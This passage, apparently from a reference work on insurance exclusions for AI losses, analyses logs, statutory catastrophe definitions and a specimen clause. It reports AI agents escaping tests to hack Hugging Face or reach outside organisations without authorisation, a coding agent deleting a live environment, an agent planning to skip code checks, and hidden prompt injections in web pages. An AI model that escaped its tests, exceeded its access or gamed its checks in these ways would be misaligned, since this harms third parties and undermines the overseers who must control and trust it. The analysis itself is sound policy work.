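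| Permissions | Had somebody removed the limit on unapproved spending? | The wholesaler or the vendor |
| Web pages the agent read | Did one of them contain hidden instructions? | The page's owner, who may have changed it since |

An agent that works with others needs a fuller record than this. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) drew on 23 experts to work out what a report of an attack on an agent should contain. It adds the agent's memory, the versions of its tools and the messages between it and any smaller agents it directs. The memory matters because an attacker might have planted a false note there months before the egg order.

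The insurer has to prove that an exclusion applies, but it holds almost none of this evidence. The provider is not a party to the policy and may not want to share records that suggest its model was at fault. The wholesaler would lose its claim if its logs showed that the model had failed, so it has a reason not to keep detailed ones. An insurer could require logs as a condition of cover, as Trout and colleagues recommend, but a small business might then lose a valid claim because it kept poor records.

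The law will not fill this gap soon. Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months but does not specify which details of tool calls, memory or delegation they must contain. These duties apply to high-risk systems, which are unlikely to include an agent that buys eggs, and do not start until December 2027. Companies may also not know that AI was involved in a loss. The insurer Allianz warns that employees may use public AI tools without approval, which makes AI's part in a loss hard to trace (Hinton, 2026, *AI Losses Are Hiding Inside Other Insurance Claims, Allianz Says*).

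Good records may also show that both the model and the policyholder's setup contributed to a loss. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) treats an incident as a chain of causes that includes the model's training, the agent's surroundings and its errors in doing the task. It describes a customer support agent that gives generic advice because a limit on data requests sometimes stops it from seeing a customer's orders. An insurer could blame the model for answering anyway, while the policyholder could blame its own setup. If both were causes, the exclusion would usually prevail under the general English rule, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly might well find for the policyholder.

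### Running the failure again

Trout and colleagues suggest that an investigator test the model directly by sending it the same prompts without the customer's software. If the bare model makes the egg mistake in 20 out of 1,000 runs and the wholesaler's complete system makes it in 25, the model probably caused the mistake in the original order. If the bare model makes the mistake only twice, the wholesaler's setup is the more likely cause.

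This test works only if the investigator can recreate the conditions. Model output usually involves some randomness, so a single rerun proves little. The provider may have updated or retired the version that placed the order, and a web page with hidden instructions may have disappeared. If several agents were running at once, the result may have depended on which one finished first. In *Artificial Insurance*, Kenneally (2026) lists assumptions behind existing insurance that AI strains, including the assumption that failures are deterministic, meaning that they recur under the same conditions.

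The model's written reasoning, if someone saved it, can help explain what happened. For example, Ezell and colleagues cite an OpenAI test in which an agent's reasoning revealed a plan to cheat by skipping checks on its code. But they report that training a model to avoid such statements can teach it to hide the behavior, so reasoning that reveals no such plan is weak evidence that the model worked properly. Researchers can sometimes study a model's internal activity, but Trout and colleagues doubt that this will be practical for insurance claims soon, because the methods are immature and require extensive access to the model.

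Joani Green of the security consultancy S-RM says in a report for the insurer AXA XL that "traditional logs may not be enough to understand what happened" (described in Hinton 2026, *One AI Failure, Four Policies*). A full investigation would also cost far more than the eggs. Trout and colleagues expect few claims to be large enough to justify one, so insurers would probably settle most small disputes by guesswork or negotiation.

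### A wrong answer and a bad update

Even with perfect evidence, the exclusion would be too broad, because it removes cover for isolated losses as well as for the shared failure that threatens the insurer. If the logs prove that the model misread the number of eggs, the insurer can refuse the claim, although only one wholesaler lost money and any insurer could have paid. A lawyer who files a brief with an invented citation would lose cover in the same way.

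Small losses of this kind could be common. Hinton cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which measured hallucination rates of 22% to 94% across 26 leading models. Tests can be harder than everyday work, but wrong answers are clearly part of how these models normally perform. A policyholder could therefore argue that a wrong answer is not a "failure".

Insurers already sell cover for hallucinations. Leung and colleagues counted eight AI insurance products that advertise it, including one from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, where Trout works. If a policy covered hallucinations but excluded those that began in a foundation model, it might leave the customer with so little cover that a court could call it illusory.

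The exclusion would separate the losses better if it applied only when one failure harmed many customers. A drafter could borrow the threshold in Houston Casualty's cyber clause, 150 affected customers within ninety days, but would also have to define what makes two losses part of the same failure. If all mistakes by the same model counted as one failure, 150 unrelated wrong answers from a popular model would trigger the exclusion. Trout and colleagues discuss this problem for clauses that combine several losses into one, and note that billions of dollars depended on whether the attacks on the Twin Towers were one event or two. They suggest stating in the policy whether similar hallucinations from one bad dataset count as a single loss.

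Tracing a failure to a dataset would be hard, but a model's version and the relevant dates are often public. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, then reversed it about a week later. Ezell and colleagues observe that the cause was not obvious even to OpenAI. An insurer would not need to know the cause, because the dates of the update and its reversal would identify the customers who used the faulty version. Providers also publish outage notices and accounts of what went wrong. Adding a correlation condition could therefore make the exclusion both narrower and easier to prove.

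The insurer would still have to show that the bad update caused each loss. This is simple for an outage, because the model was either available at the time or it wasn't. It is harder for wrong answers, because the model also made errors before the update. Suppose a model normally gets 2% of a certain kind of question wrong, and an update raises that to 10%. Four out of five errors after the update are then additional, so the insurer can show that the update probably caused any particular loss. If the rate rises only to 3%, just one error in three is additional, and the insurer can't show this for any single loss, even though it is paying 50% more claims. Across thousands of policies, a small decline in quality could cost the insurer more than a large failure that it was able to exclude.

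### Losses without a failed model

AI losses can also accumulate while every foundation model works properly. *One In Three AI Suppliers Flagged For Critical Flaws* (Hinton, 2026) reports that hackers tampered with the open-source AI tool LiteLLM in March 2026, and that their version stayed online for just 40 minutes. The data company Mercor installed it and later reported a breach. A drafter could extend the exclusion to such shared tools, but other sources of accumulation don't involve a faulty product. *RAND Read The Filings* (Hinton, 2026) reports that researchers at the think tank RAND list five mechanisms. One is dependence on a common model, and another is a court ruling that makes a widespread use of AI unlawful, so that many companies face claims over the same practice.

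The hardest losses to exclude may come from AI agents reacting to one another. For example, if a few farms stop supplying eggs, the ordering agents at several hundred wholesalers might each buy a little extra as a precaution, which deepens the shortage and leads the others to buy more. Bakeries across the country could then have to close for a week. The agents may run on models from different providers, and none of them has hallucinated or gone offline, so an exclusion for upstream failures would not apply.

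Trout and colleagues compare such feedback loops with bank runs and with the sudden market crashes that trading programs can cause. The evidence for them among AI agents is still slight. In early 2023, people prompted Microsoft's Bing chatbot to adopt a hostile persona and posted the results online. The chatbot then found those posts in its searches, which made the persona easier to bring out again. In a more recent study, two agents each correctly judged the same message to be a scam, but then agreed with each other without checking independently. Neither case was a catastrophe. Trout and colleagues estimate that at most fifty people worldwide study multi-agent failures full-time, and they leave open how policies should handle the losses.

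Better logs would help less here than in the case of the single wholesaler. Each company's records would show its agent making a sensible purchase, and an investigator would need to combine records from hundreds of competitors, whose computer clocks may not match. Removing any one agent would not have prevented the shortage, just as removing one thermostat would not have prevented the blackout in the earlier example. An insurer could avoid the question of cause by excluding any shortage above a certain size, but people can also cause egg shortages by hoarding, so the exclusion would apply even to shortages that no AI agent helped cause.

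## Legal definitions of an AI catastrophe as a possible trigger

Lawmakers have already written several definitions of an AI catastrophe that an insurer could use. In September 2025 California enacted SB 53, which requires the largest AI developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. It defines a "catastrophic risk" by a number of casualties, a dollar amount and a list of dangerous conduct. New York has since adopted nearly the same definition, and AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) lists Illinois as the third state with a law on frontier AI (the most capable models). The AI exclusions insurers have filed contain no casualty or dollar figures.

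Insurers could cite such a definition in a policy, as the American nuclear exclusion cites a federal statute, if they could prove after a loss that each part of the definition had been met.

### What California counts as a catastrophe

AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an archive's copy of the enacted text, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's work on a frontier model "will materially contribute" to a disaster. The disaster has to meet three conditions:

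1. It kills or seriously injures more than 50 people, or causes more than $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property.
2. The harm arises from a single incident.
3. In that incident, the model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; or carries out a cyberattack, murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user.

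The casualty threshold is easy to apply, because hospitals and police will usually have counted the victims before an insurer has to decide a claim. But it is a poor measure of what insurers can afford, since a single coach crash can seriously injure 51 people, enough to meet the threshold. A California Assembly analysis of an earlier draft gives the threshold as 100.

The money threshold is harder to interpret. Property can be "tangible or intangible", and a fall in the value of shares does not count, but the law has no provision on lost income. If a faulty model update cost 50,000 firms $40,000 each in lost trade, the total would be $2 billion, but a policyholder could argue that nobody's property was damaged or lost. In support, the policyholder could point out that the earlier draft counted damage to "rights in money or property", while the enacted text omits money. The insurer could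 reply that lawmakers would have had no reason to exclude falls in share value if the definition already left out purely financial losses. Both arguments are reasonable, but a court that reads exclusions narrowly would probably prefer the policyholder's.

The single-incident condition also became narrower. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a draft that covered a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct". If an AI agent spent six months defrauding 20,000 people of $60,000 each, the total loss of $1.2 billion would clearly come from one scheme. Under the enacted words, a policyholder could argue that there were 20,000 incidents, each far below $1 billion.

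But the list of conduct narrows the definition far more than the numbers do. An agent that misreads a sensor and shuts down the power grid for a week might cause hundreds of deaths. It has not helped with a weapon, attacked a computer or escaped anyone's control, and a human operator who made the same mistake would not be guilty of murder. SB 53's definition therefore covers neither the shutdown nor the faulty update at 50,000 firms. This makes sense in a law about dangerous capabilities, but an exclusion based on the definition would leave insurers to pay for two of the losses they could least afford.

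Most of the crimes on the list also require a state of mind, which is a further problem. An agent might send $1.2 billion to the wrong bank because it confused two names, and a human who did that would not be a thief. If the agent instead sent the money away to rent computers for itself, that would look much more like theft, but the insurer would have to prove something like intention. SB 53 doesn't specify how to establish a model's intention, and the model's written reasoning is not always reliable evidence of it.

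An attack can also fall outside the legal definition because humans were involved. If a gang tells a model which hospitals to attack and watches its progress, the model is under human oversight and has not evaded anyone's control. The same attack would meet the definition if an agent carried it out unsupervised. To distinguish the two cases, the insurer would need records of how closely the gang watched the model, and the gang is unlikely to provide them.

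To exclude a weapons claim, an insurer would need an expert to testify that the model's help was "expert-level". SB 53 also doesn't count information that anyone could get "in a substantially similar form" without a foundation model, so a policyholder could produce a chemistry textbook and argue that the model had added nothing to it. The insurer's best evidence against this would be the user's conversations with the model, if the developer still had them, because they could show the model correcting the user's mistakes, which a textbook can't do.

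### Ordinary software and "materially contribute"

California does not define "materially contribute", but courts have used similar tests for injuries with several causes. In *Bonnington Castings v Wardlaw* (1956), Britain's House of Lords heard the case of a worker who breathed harmful dust from two sources, only one of which was his employer's fault. It held that any contribution to the disease was material unless it was negligible. California's standard jury instructions require a "substantial factor" to be more than a remote or trivial factor.

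On that approach, an insurer can meet the test fairly easily. If AI agents controlled a tenth of the thermostats that overloaded a grid, a court might well find that they had contributed materially, even though the other nine-tenths would have overloaded it anyway. The test is still narrower than the broad reading of "arising out of", because the routing software in the cyclist's case would probably not meet it. A claims handler would have trouble with cases between these two, such as one where the agents controlled perhaps 2% of the thermostats.

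SB 53 uses the phrase a second time, in a carve-out for ordinary software. A catastrophic risk does not include harm from a frontier model "in combination with other software" if the model "did not materially contribute to the harm". The main definition already requires a material contribution, but that contribution can come from the developer's activities, including its deployment of the model. The carve-out depends on whether the model itself contributed. Suppose a hospital's records system uses a model to write summaries, and an ordinary database error mixes up patients' blood types. Deploying the whole system arguably contributed to the deaths that followed, but the carve-out applies because the summaries did not.

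This sentence is probably the most useful part of SB 53 for someone drafting an exclusion. No filed AI exclusion contains anything like it. Similar wording in an exclusion would help a firm such as the tax software company that could lose cover under Berkley's wording merely because its product includes a chatbot.

However, the position of the material contribution requirement in the policy would affect who bears the burden of proof. If the insurer copied it as a carve-back, the policyholder in most American states would have to prove that the model did *not* materially contribute. A hospital would then need the developer's records to show that the summaries were harmless. A drafter who wanted to preserve coverage for ordinary software would instead put the requirement in the exclusion's trigger, so that the insurer had to prove material contribution.

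### New York, the European Union and Congress

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and, on March 27, 2026, signed an amendment that replaced most of it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a note by the law firm Wiley. The law takes effect on January 1, 2027. The current text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats California's thresholds, list of conduct and exceptions.

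The original version had other causal tests. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* notes that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, and JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* describes harm "caused or materially enabled" by events such as a model's autonomous behavior. These tests would have produced different results in an exclusion. If one user in ten million gets a model to help with a weapon, an attack is hardly a probable consequence of releasing the model, but the model may still have contributed materially to it. An insurer would therefore want the version New York kept.

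The EU's AI Act has two relevant definitions, and neither resembles California's. A "serious incident" is one in which an AI system "directly or indirectly" leads to a single death, serious harm to someone's health, serious harm to property or the environment, or a "serious and irreversible" disruption of critical infrastructure. It also includes breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, so a biased hiring program could cause one. Regulators may want reports of all these incidents, but liability insurers routinely pay claims for single deaths.

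The act's definition of "systemic risk" comes closer to what worries insurers, and is the only one of the four statutory definitions that refers to anything like accumulation. It concerns the most capable general-purpose models and effects that can spread "at scale across the value chain", meaning through the businesses that build on a model. It gives no figure for how large or widespread the effects must be, and the European Commission uses it to classify models rather than losses.

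| Definition | Harm threshold | Conduct | Causal test | Who decides that an event qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in property damage or loss | Weapons help, unsupervised crime or cyberattack, or escape from control | "Materially contribute" | No one formally; the developer reports and a state office reviews |
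| New York, RAISE Act as amended | Same as California | Same as California | Same as California | No one formally; the developer reports and a state office reviews |
| EU, serious incident | One death is enough | Any incident or malfunction | "Directly or indirectly" leads to the harm | The provider reports and regulators can investigate |
| EU, systemic risk | "Significant impact", with no figure | None listed | The risk must come from the model's high-impact capabilities | The Commission, for models only |

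Congress has not passed a comparable law. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reports that Anthropic has circulated a draft bill that would treat models above 10^25 training operations as frontier models. Under the draft, the government could block a model only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). A court's ruling would be better evidence for an insurer than a developer's report, but it would concern a disaster that had not happened.

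### The training threshold

California and New York apply their definitions only to frontier models, meaning foundation models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. Both states count the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by reward) or other material change by the developer, so a model can exceed the threshold after its release. For example, a developer that uses 8 × 10^25 operations at first and 3 × 10^25 on later improvements reaches a total of 1.1 × 10^26. A clause based on the statute would start applying to the product on the day of the update, and the customer would have no way of knowing.

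The EU's threshold of 10^25 operations is a tenth of the American figure. A provider whose model exceeds it can try to show that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. According to the act's introduction, the total includes computation used to generate synthetic training data. California's text does not mention synthetic data, so the two laws might give different totals for a small model trained on millions of answers written by a large one.

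On December 4, 2026, the American threshold turned out to miss much of what it was meant to cover. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. backslashN (2026) relays, in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, Anthropic's clarification that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, so it is comparable with California's count. Vladimir Nesov pointed out in a comment there that Anthropic's largest models could still exceed the threshold, since Kaplan wrote only "most".

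Suppose terrorists use one of the smaller Claude models to make a nerve agent and kill 400 people. The casualties, the single incident and the expert-level help could all match California's definition, but an exclusion based on that definition would not apply, because training the model took 7 × 10^25 operations, fewer than the definition requires. The attack and the insurers' losses would be the same if training had taken more operations.

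An insurer would also struggle to prove the figure for a given model. Developers usually keep it secret for competitive reasons, and outsiders guess badly. On November 30 David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, estimated that leading models used roughly 10^27 operations, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). Four days later Kaplan revealed that most of the year's Claude models had used less than a tenth of that. Even Kaplan's statement would not settle a claim, because it doesn't give the total for the model the terrorists used.

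Anthropic has recommended a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOPs since June. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said that relying on 10^26 FLOPs had left the Hugging Face incident outside regulation, according to a Chinese news report (凤凰网, 2026, *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*). In that incident, OpenAI's models escaped from a test and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had originally opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

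A lower threshold would cover more models each year. In April 2025, Kumar and Manning forecast in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* that between 103 and 306 foundation models would exceed 10^25 operations by the end of 2028. Sacks objects that lowering the threshold would burden small companies. The new threshold would also soon be out of date. Nesov guesses that better training methods in 2026 alone cut the computation needed for a given ability to about a third.

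The first version of New York's RAISE Act also required training to have cost more than $100 million, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, but the amendment removed this test. A cost test would have become outdated in the same way. OpenAI's chief scientist has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text. Kaplan objects that this ignores reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code, the abilities that matter most for weapons and cyberattacks.

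Lawmakers use these training thresholds because a developer needs to know before training whether the law will apply. SB 53 requires California's technology department to consider this need when it recommends updates to the definition, which it must do every year from January 2027. An insurance claim comes after the harm, when it is clear whether people died. A clause that already requires a disaster doesn't need a training threshold to keep out trivial losses, so an insurer could leave the threshold out. Including it would mainly give policyholders another argument against the exclusion.

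California has almost done so itself. SB 53's whistleblower protections use the same definition of catastrophic risk but apply it to any foundation model from a "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or begun to train, at least one model above the threshold. The smaller Claude model would then count if Anthropic had ever trained a large enough one, but regardless of how many deaths it contributed to, a model from an efficient rival would not count if that rival had never trained a model above the threshold.

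Those yearly reviews would also complicate any policy that referred to the statute. If the policy adopted the definition "as amended", the legislature could change the coverage partway through the year. If it kept the 2025 text, the insurer might have to defend a number that California had since dropped.

### The Critical AI Occurrence

Trout (2024) wanted a definition for a different purpose, to make sure that somebody paid. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* proposed that developers of frontier models be liable for "Critical AI Occurrences", modeled on the extraordinary nuclear occurrence. The criteria might combine a monetary threshold, particular technical failures, types of threat such as biological weapons, and targets such as critical infrastructure. Trout gave no figures and did not say who would apply the criteria.

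The developer's liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove carelessness, and exclusive, so nobody else would be liable. It would also be capped, since insurers could not otherwise offer affordable cover. Trout doubted that a cap much above $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thought it would just lead them to do less.

Developers would have to buy insurance for this liability, partly because a company unable to pay for a disaster has too little to lose from causing one. Another reason is the winner's curse, in which the developer that most underestimates the danger moves fastest and wins the market. A premium would make that developer pay something for the risk in advance. Trout also expected insurers to pool their capacity, inspect developers and fund safety research, as nuclear insurers do.

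An insurer would have to change this definition to use it as an exclusion. Trout included events that "easily could have caused" a catastrophe as well as those that did. That breadth suits a liability rule, because a victim of a near miss deserves compensation too. In an exclusion, it would deny cover to a shop with $20,000 of spoiled stock because an AI agent had nearly brought down the national grid. Trout was also concerned with losses that are catastrophic but still insurable, whereas an exclusion mainly has to deal with uninsurable ones, which Trout left to a separate paper on the government as insurer of last resort.

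If a legislature adopted the whole scheme, other insurers would have much less need for an exclusion. Only the developer would be liable for a Critical AI Occurrence, so the liability insurers of others, such as hospitals and accountants, would face no claims over one. Businesses might still claim for their own damage and lost income under property and cyber policies, which could exclude whatever the developers' compulsory insurance paid.

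### A risk in advance and a loss afterward

SB 53 and the RAISE Act define a risk that exists before anyone is hurt. A developer can assess that risk by asking what a model might do, but a claims handler has to find out what happened in a particular case, such as a factory fire or a lawsuit. If an exclusion copied California's wording exactly, the insurer would have to prove that the risk had been foreseeable as well as that the disaster had occurred. The policy would therefore cover unforeseeable catastrophes, which insurers are least likely to have priced.

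Both laws have a term for past events, "critical safety incident", but it doesn't single out catastrophes. One branch covers harm from "the materialization of a catastrophic risk", so it depends on the definition of that risk. Another covers loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury, so a single non-fatal injury would qualify. A developer must also report some cases in which a model deceives the developer to get around its controls, even if nobody has suffered a loss.

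A broad definition does little harm in a reporting law. A developer that reports an incident that turns out to be minor wastes a few hours, whereas a policyholder whose claim is excluded may lose the business. The rules of interpretation differ accordingly. SB 53 instructs courts to construe it "liberally", while courts read insurance exclusions narrowly. A judge might count lost income as property damage when the state penalizes a developer for failing to report an incident, but read the same words much more narrowly when a bakery claims on its policy. The insurer would then lose the main benefit of borrowing the definition.

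Tran finds the same imbalance in AI governance generally. Researchers and regulators have concentrated on classifying risks, assessing impacts and auditing systems in advance, and have given much less attention to who is responsible once harm occurs. The state laws fit this description. California's Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but SB 53 doesn't authorize it to declare that a catastrophe has occurred, whereas the Treasury can declare an act of terrorism. Americans for Responsible Innovation complains in *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) that enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblowers and the state attorney general's suspicions.

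An insurer could not count on seeing the reports either. California gives a developer 15 days after discovering an incident to report it, which is fast enough for most claims. But the reports are exempt from the state's public records law, and the office will publish only anonymous totals once a year. New York's RAISE Act requires a report within 72 hours and also exempts it from disclosure. An insurer might get a copy from the developer through a lawsuit. Even then, the RAISE Act expressly leaves the developer free to argue that another person or factor was responsible for the harm.

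New York has the more promising institution. Its reports go to a new office inside the Department of Financial Services, which also supervises the state's insurers. The law lets the office make rules about information after an incident, and the office could conceivably publish findings that a policy might refer to. However, the law does not currently require the office to determine what caused an incident or how much damage it did, and the office's first annual report is not due until 2028.

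## A catastrophic AI exclusion drafted and tested on real losses

Earlier wordings contain most of what a catastrophe exclusion would need. California's statute lists dangerous conduct, Houston Casualty's clause measures how widely a loss has spread, and the Treasury can certify an act as terrorism for all insurers at once. A drafter could combine provisions like these and allow an insurer to refuse a claim only when all of them are met.

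### A specimen clause

The wording below is this reference's own illustration. No insurer has filed it, and the panel in part 5 does not exist.

> **Catastrophic AI exclusion (specimen)**
>
> The insurer will not pay for loss caused by a declared AI catastrophe. An event is a declared AI catastrophe only if:
>
> 1. **System.** The event involved a general-purpose AI model, or software built on one.
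> 2. **Conduct.** The system (a) gave substantial help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or radiological weapon; (b) broke into a computer system, or helped someone do so; (c) took a harmful action that its operator had not authorized; or (d) produced the same fault for many unrelated customers.
> 3. **Contribution.** The total loss would have been less than half as large without that conduct by all the AI systems involved.
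> 4. **Size.** The event would cost insurers worldwide more than $50 billion if no policy contained this exclusion.
> 5. **Declaration.** Within 180 days of the event's start, the panel named in this policy published the event's dates and a finding that parts 1 to 4 are true. That finding is conclusive.
>
> **Ordinary software failure.** This exclusion does not apply to a bug, outage, faulty update or wrong setting that would have caused the same loss in software without an AI model. The insurer must prove that this paragraph does not apply.

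Part 1 leaves out regression models and simple thermostats. It sets no minimum for training computation, because a model trained with less can do the same harm. Part 2 starts from the list in California's statute and adds shared faults, which the statute omits. Part 3 gives a proportion because "materially contribute" doesn't specify one. It also counts all the AI systems together, so a policyholder can't argue that each of half a million thermostats contributed too little to matter.

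The $50 billion figure in part 4 comes from Trout and colleagues, who use it as a rule of thumb for losses that conventional private markets can hardly insure. They expect catastrophes in the low tens of billions to strain insurers without exceeding their capacity. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, puts insurers' losses from the September 11, 2001 attacks at $32.5 billion, roughly $50 billion or more in today's money. Those losses drove many insurers out of terrorism cover. The words "if no policy contained this exclusion" prevent circularity. Without them, insurers would owe nothing once the exclusion applied, so the event would no longer be large enough to exclude.

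### Six losses

The table shows the result of applying each part of the exclusion alone, then the result of applying the whole clause. When applied alone, the conduct test applies to any software, and the contribution test to any AI conduct. "Covered" means only that this exclusion would not remove cover; the policy might still not pay for other reasons.

| Loss | System | Conduct | Contribution | Size | Declaration | Whole clause |
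|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike outage, July 2024 | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Amazon cloud outage, December 2025 | Excluded | Disputed | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Binance theft, October 2026 | Disputed | Excluded | Disputed | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| AI agents that left their tests, 2026 | Excluded | Excluded | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered |
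| One wrong chatbot answer | Disputed | Covered | Excluded | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Pathogen release with AI help (hypothetical) | Excluded | Excluded | Disputed | Excluded | Disputed | Disputed |

The declaration results for the five real losses are all "covered" for the trivial reason that nobody has declared anything.

**CrowdStrike.** In July 2024 an update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and delaying hospital appointments. CrowdStrike's software includes machine-learning models, so an insurer using Berkley's wording could have argued that a lawsuit over the outage arose from a product "incorporating" AI. But those models played no part in the crash, which happened because the update required 21 inputs and the program supplied only 20. No general-purpose model was involved either, so the system and contribution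 tests both leave the loss covered. The conduct test alone would exclude it, because many unrelated customers suffered the same fault. Trout puts the global cost at tens of billions of dollars, but early estimates of the insured part were around $1.5 billion or less, far below the threshold in part 4. The carve-back would have kept the loss covered even if the cost had been higher.

In December 2025 an outage affected a tool that Amazon's cloud customers use to track their spending. The Financial Times reported that engineers had let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder, which relayed the story, said the outage lasted 13 hours. Amazon blamed "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI", and said the same thing could happen with any developer tool or by hand. A spokesperson repeated the denial in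 CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*.

Both accounts could be true: somebody may have given the agent too much access, and the agent may then have used it in a way that no engineer would have chosen. Under part 2, a policyholder could argue that the access settings authorized the deletion, while the insurer could reply that permission to change a system does not include permission to destroy it. Part 3 would depend on what an engineer with the same access would have done, which cannot be determined from logs. Amazon also had a commercial reason to blame the settings, because it sells Kiro, and a customer whose policy excluded AI losses would have a financial reason to do the same. GeekWire described the underlying question as who, or what, is responsible. Applying the whole clause does not require an answer, because the outage affected one service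 in one of Amazon's 39 regions and the company received no customer inquiries about it.

**Binance.** On October 29, 2026, thieves took about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. *Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) relays the company's account of the previous five months. In June an engineer downloaded a compromised developer tool. Binance replaced the computer, but the attackers had already learned who else worked on its wallets. In September they approached a second engineer with a fake job offer and a coding test that contained malware. On October 20 they used that engineer's computer and an internal AI tool to take over the systems of two wallet developers. Nine days later they ran a malicious script with stolen credentials and emptied five wallets of one currency within four minutes.

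The AI tool helped the attackers break in, so the conduct test would exclude the loss. The system test is open to argument, because the phrase "internal AI tool" leaves unclear whether Binance built the tool on a general-purpose model. Part 3 is even harder to apply. If the attackers could not have reached the two developers without the tool, its contribution was total, because they would have stolen nothing without it. If they could have reached the developers in another week by sending one more fake job offer, the tool contributed almost nothing. The same argument applies to the job offer and the stolen credentials, so either nearly every step in the attack passes the test or none does.

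The theft was an eighth of the threshold before any recoveries, and Binance had about $2.85 billion of it frozen or intercepted by November 3. Insurers may owe very little, since Binance promised in its *Security Incident Update* to use its emergency fund and its own money to cover all losses.

**Agents that left their tests.** Two incidents in the summer of 2026 come closest to the popular idea of catastrophic AI. In one, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. In the other, an Anthropic model gained "unauthorised access" to three outside organizations, according to a Euronews report relayed in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). The system, conduct and contribution tests would all exclude these losses, with little room for argument. But no public account puts the damage anywhere near $50 billion. A cyber insurer could pay for an investigation and clean-up at four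 organizations out of an ordinary year's premiums.

The incidents also show how quickly a definition can be disputed. The European Commission could open formal investigations as early as December, with fines of up to 3% of yearly sales (Stanciuc (2026), *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). But lawyers dispute whether the AI Act applies at all (Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*), and some point to its exemption for research. If the specimen clause had no size requirement, a developer's liability insurer would probably face a similar argument about whether running a risky test counts as authorizing what the agent did.

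In the Air Canada case, the chatbot's wrong answer caused the passenger's whole loss, so the contribution test alone would exclude even that small claim. It is unclear whether the chatbot meets the system test, because the airline never told the tribunal what kind of software it was, and general-purpose models were still rare in customer service. One false statement to one customer is not among the listed conduct.

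**The pathogen.** Suppose terrorists get advice from a model, release a virus and kill 200,000 people. Investigators recover the conversations, so the system and the conduct are clear. The loss is also clearly large enough. Trout and colleagues cite an estimate that direct health losses from COVID-19 exceeded $10 trillion in the United States alone, and insurers would need to owe only a small part of such a sum for the loss to qualify. But one of the terrorists was a trained biologist, and experts disagree about whether the group could have succeeded without the model. The panel may still be hearing from them on day 180. If the group had used a downloaded model, the panel might never learn that AI was involved.

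### Size does nearly all the work

The whole clause gives sensible results for the five real losses. All of them stay covered, including the two that would alarm a reader of Anthropic's risk factors. But the size test alone would also keep all five covered. Applied separately to the same losses, the system, conduct and contribution tests produce 15 results, of which 12 are "excluded" or "disputed".

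Those three tests matter only for events above $50 billion, where they determine which catastrophes the insurer still covers. Suppose a security update like CrowdStrike's caused $60 billion in losses that insurers would normally cover. They would owe all of it, because no general-purpose model was involved. If a faulty model update caused the same losses, they would owe nothing, even though the two events would be equally hard to afford. The best reason for treating them differently is that insurers have modeled ordinary outages for years and may have set money aside for them, but that reason concerns pricing, not the size of the loss.

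The threshold also misses losses that could ruin one insurer. The faulty update that costs 50,000 firms $40,000 each causes $2 billion in losses, far below the $50 billion threshold. The industry could pay that, but a small cyber insurer covering 10,000 of the firms would owe $400 million. A drafter could instead set the threshold as a share of the insurer's own capital, which Houston Casualty roughly does by counting its own customers. The policyholder would then need to know how much capital its insurer had to tell whether it was covered.

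### One catastrophe in ten thousand claims

Even a fairly accurate trigger would exclude mostly the wrong claims if catastrophes were rare. Suppose one software claim in 10,000 is a catastrophic AI loss, and an exclusion with no size test or declaration correctly excludes it but also wrongly excludes 1% of the other 9,999. For every catastrophe claim the insurer rightly refused, about 100 ordinary policyholders would lose cover they paid for. The error rate would have to fall to about 1 in 10,000 for wrongful exclusions to equal correct ones in number.

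The error rate may be higher than 1%. Courts in seven states split four to three over whether carbon monoxide in a building is pollution, and carbon monoxide is at least easy to identify.

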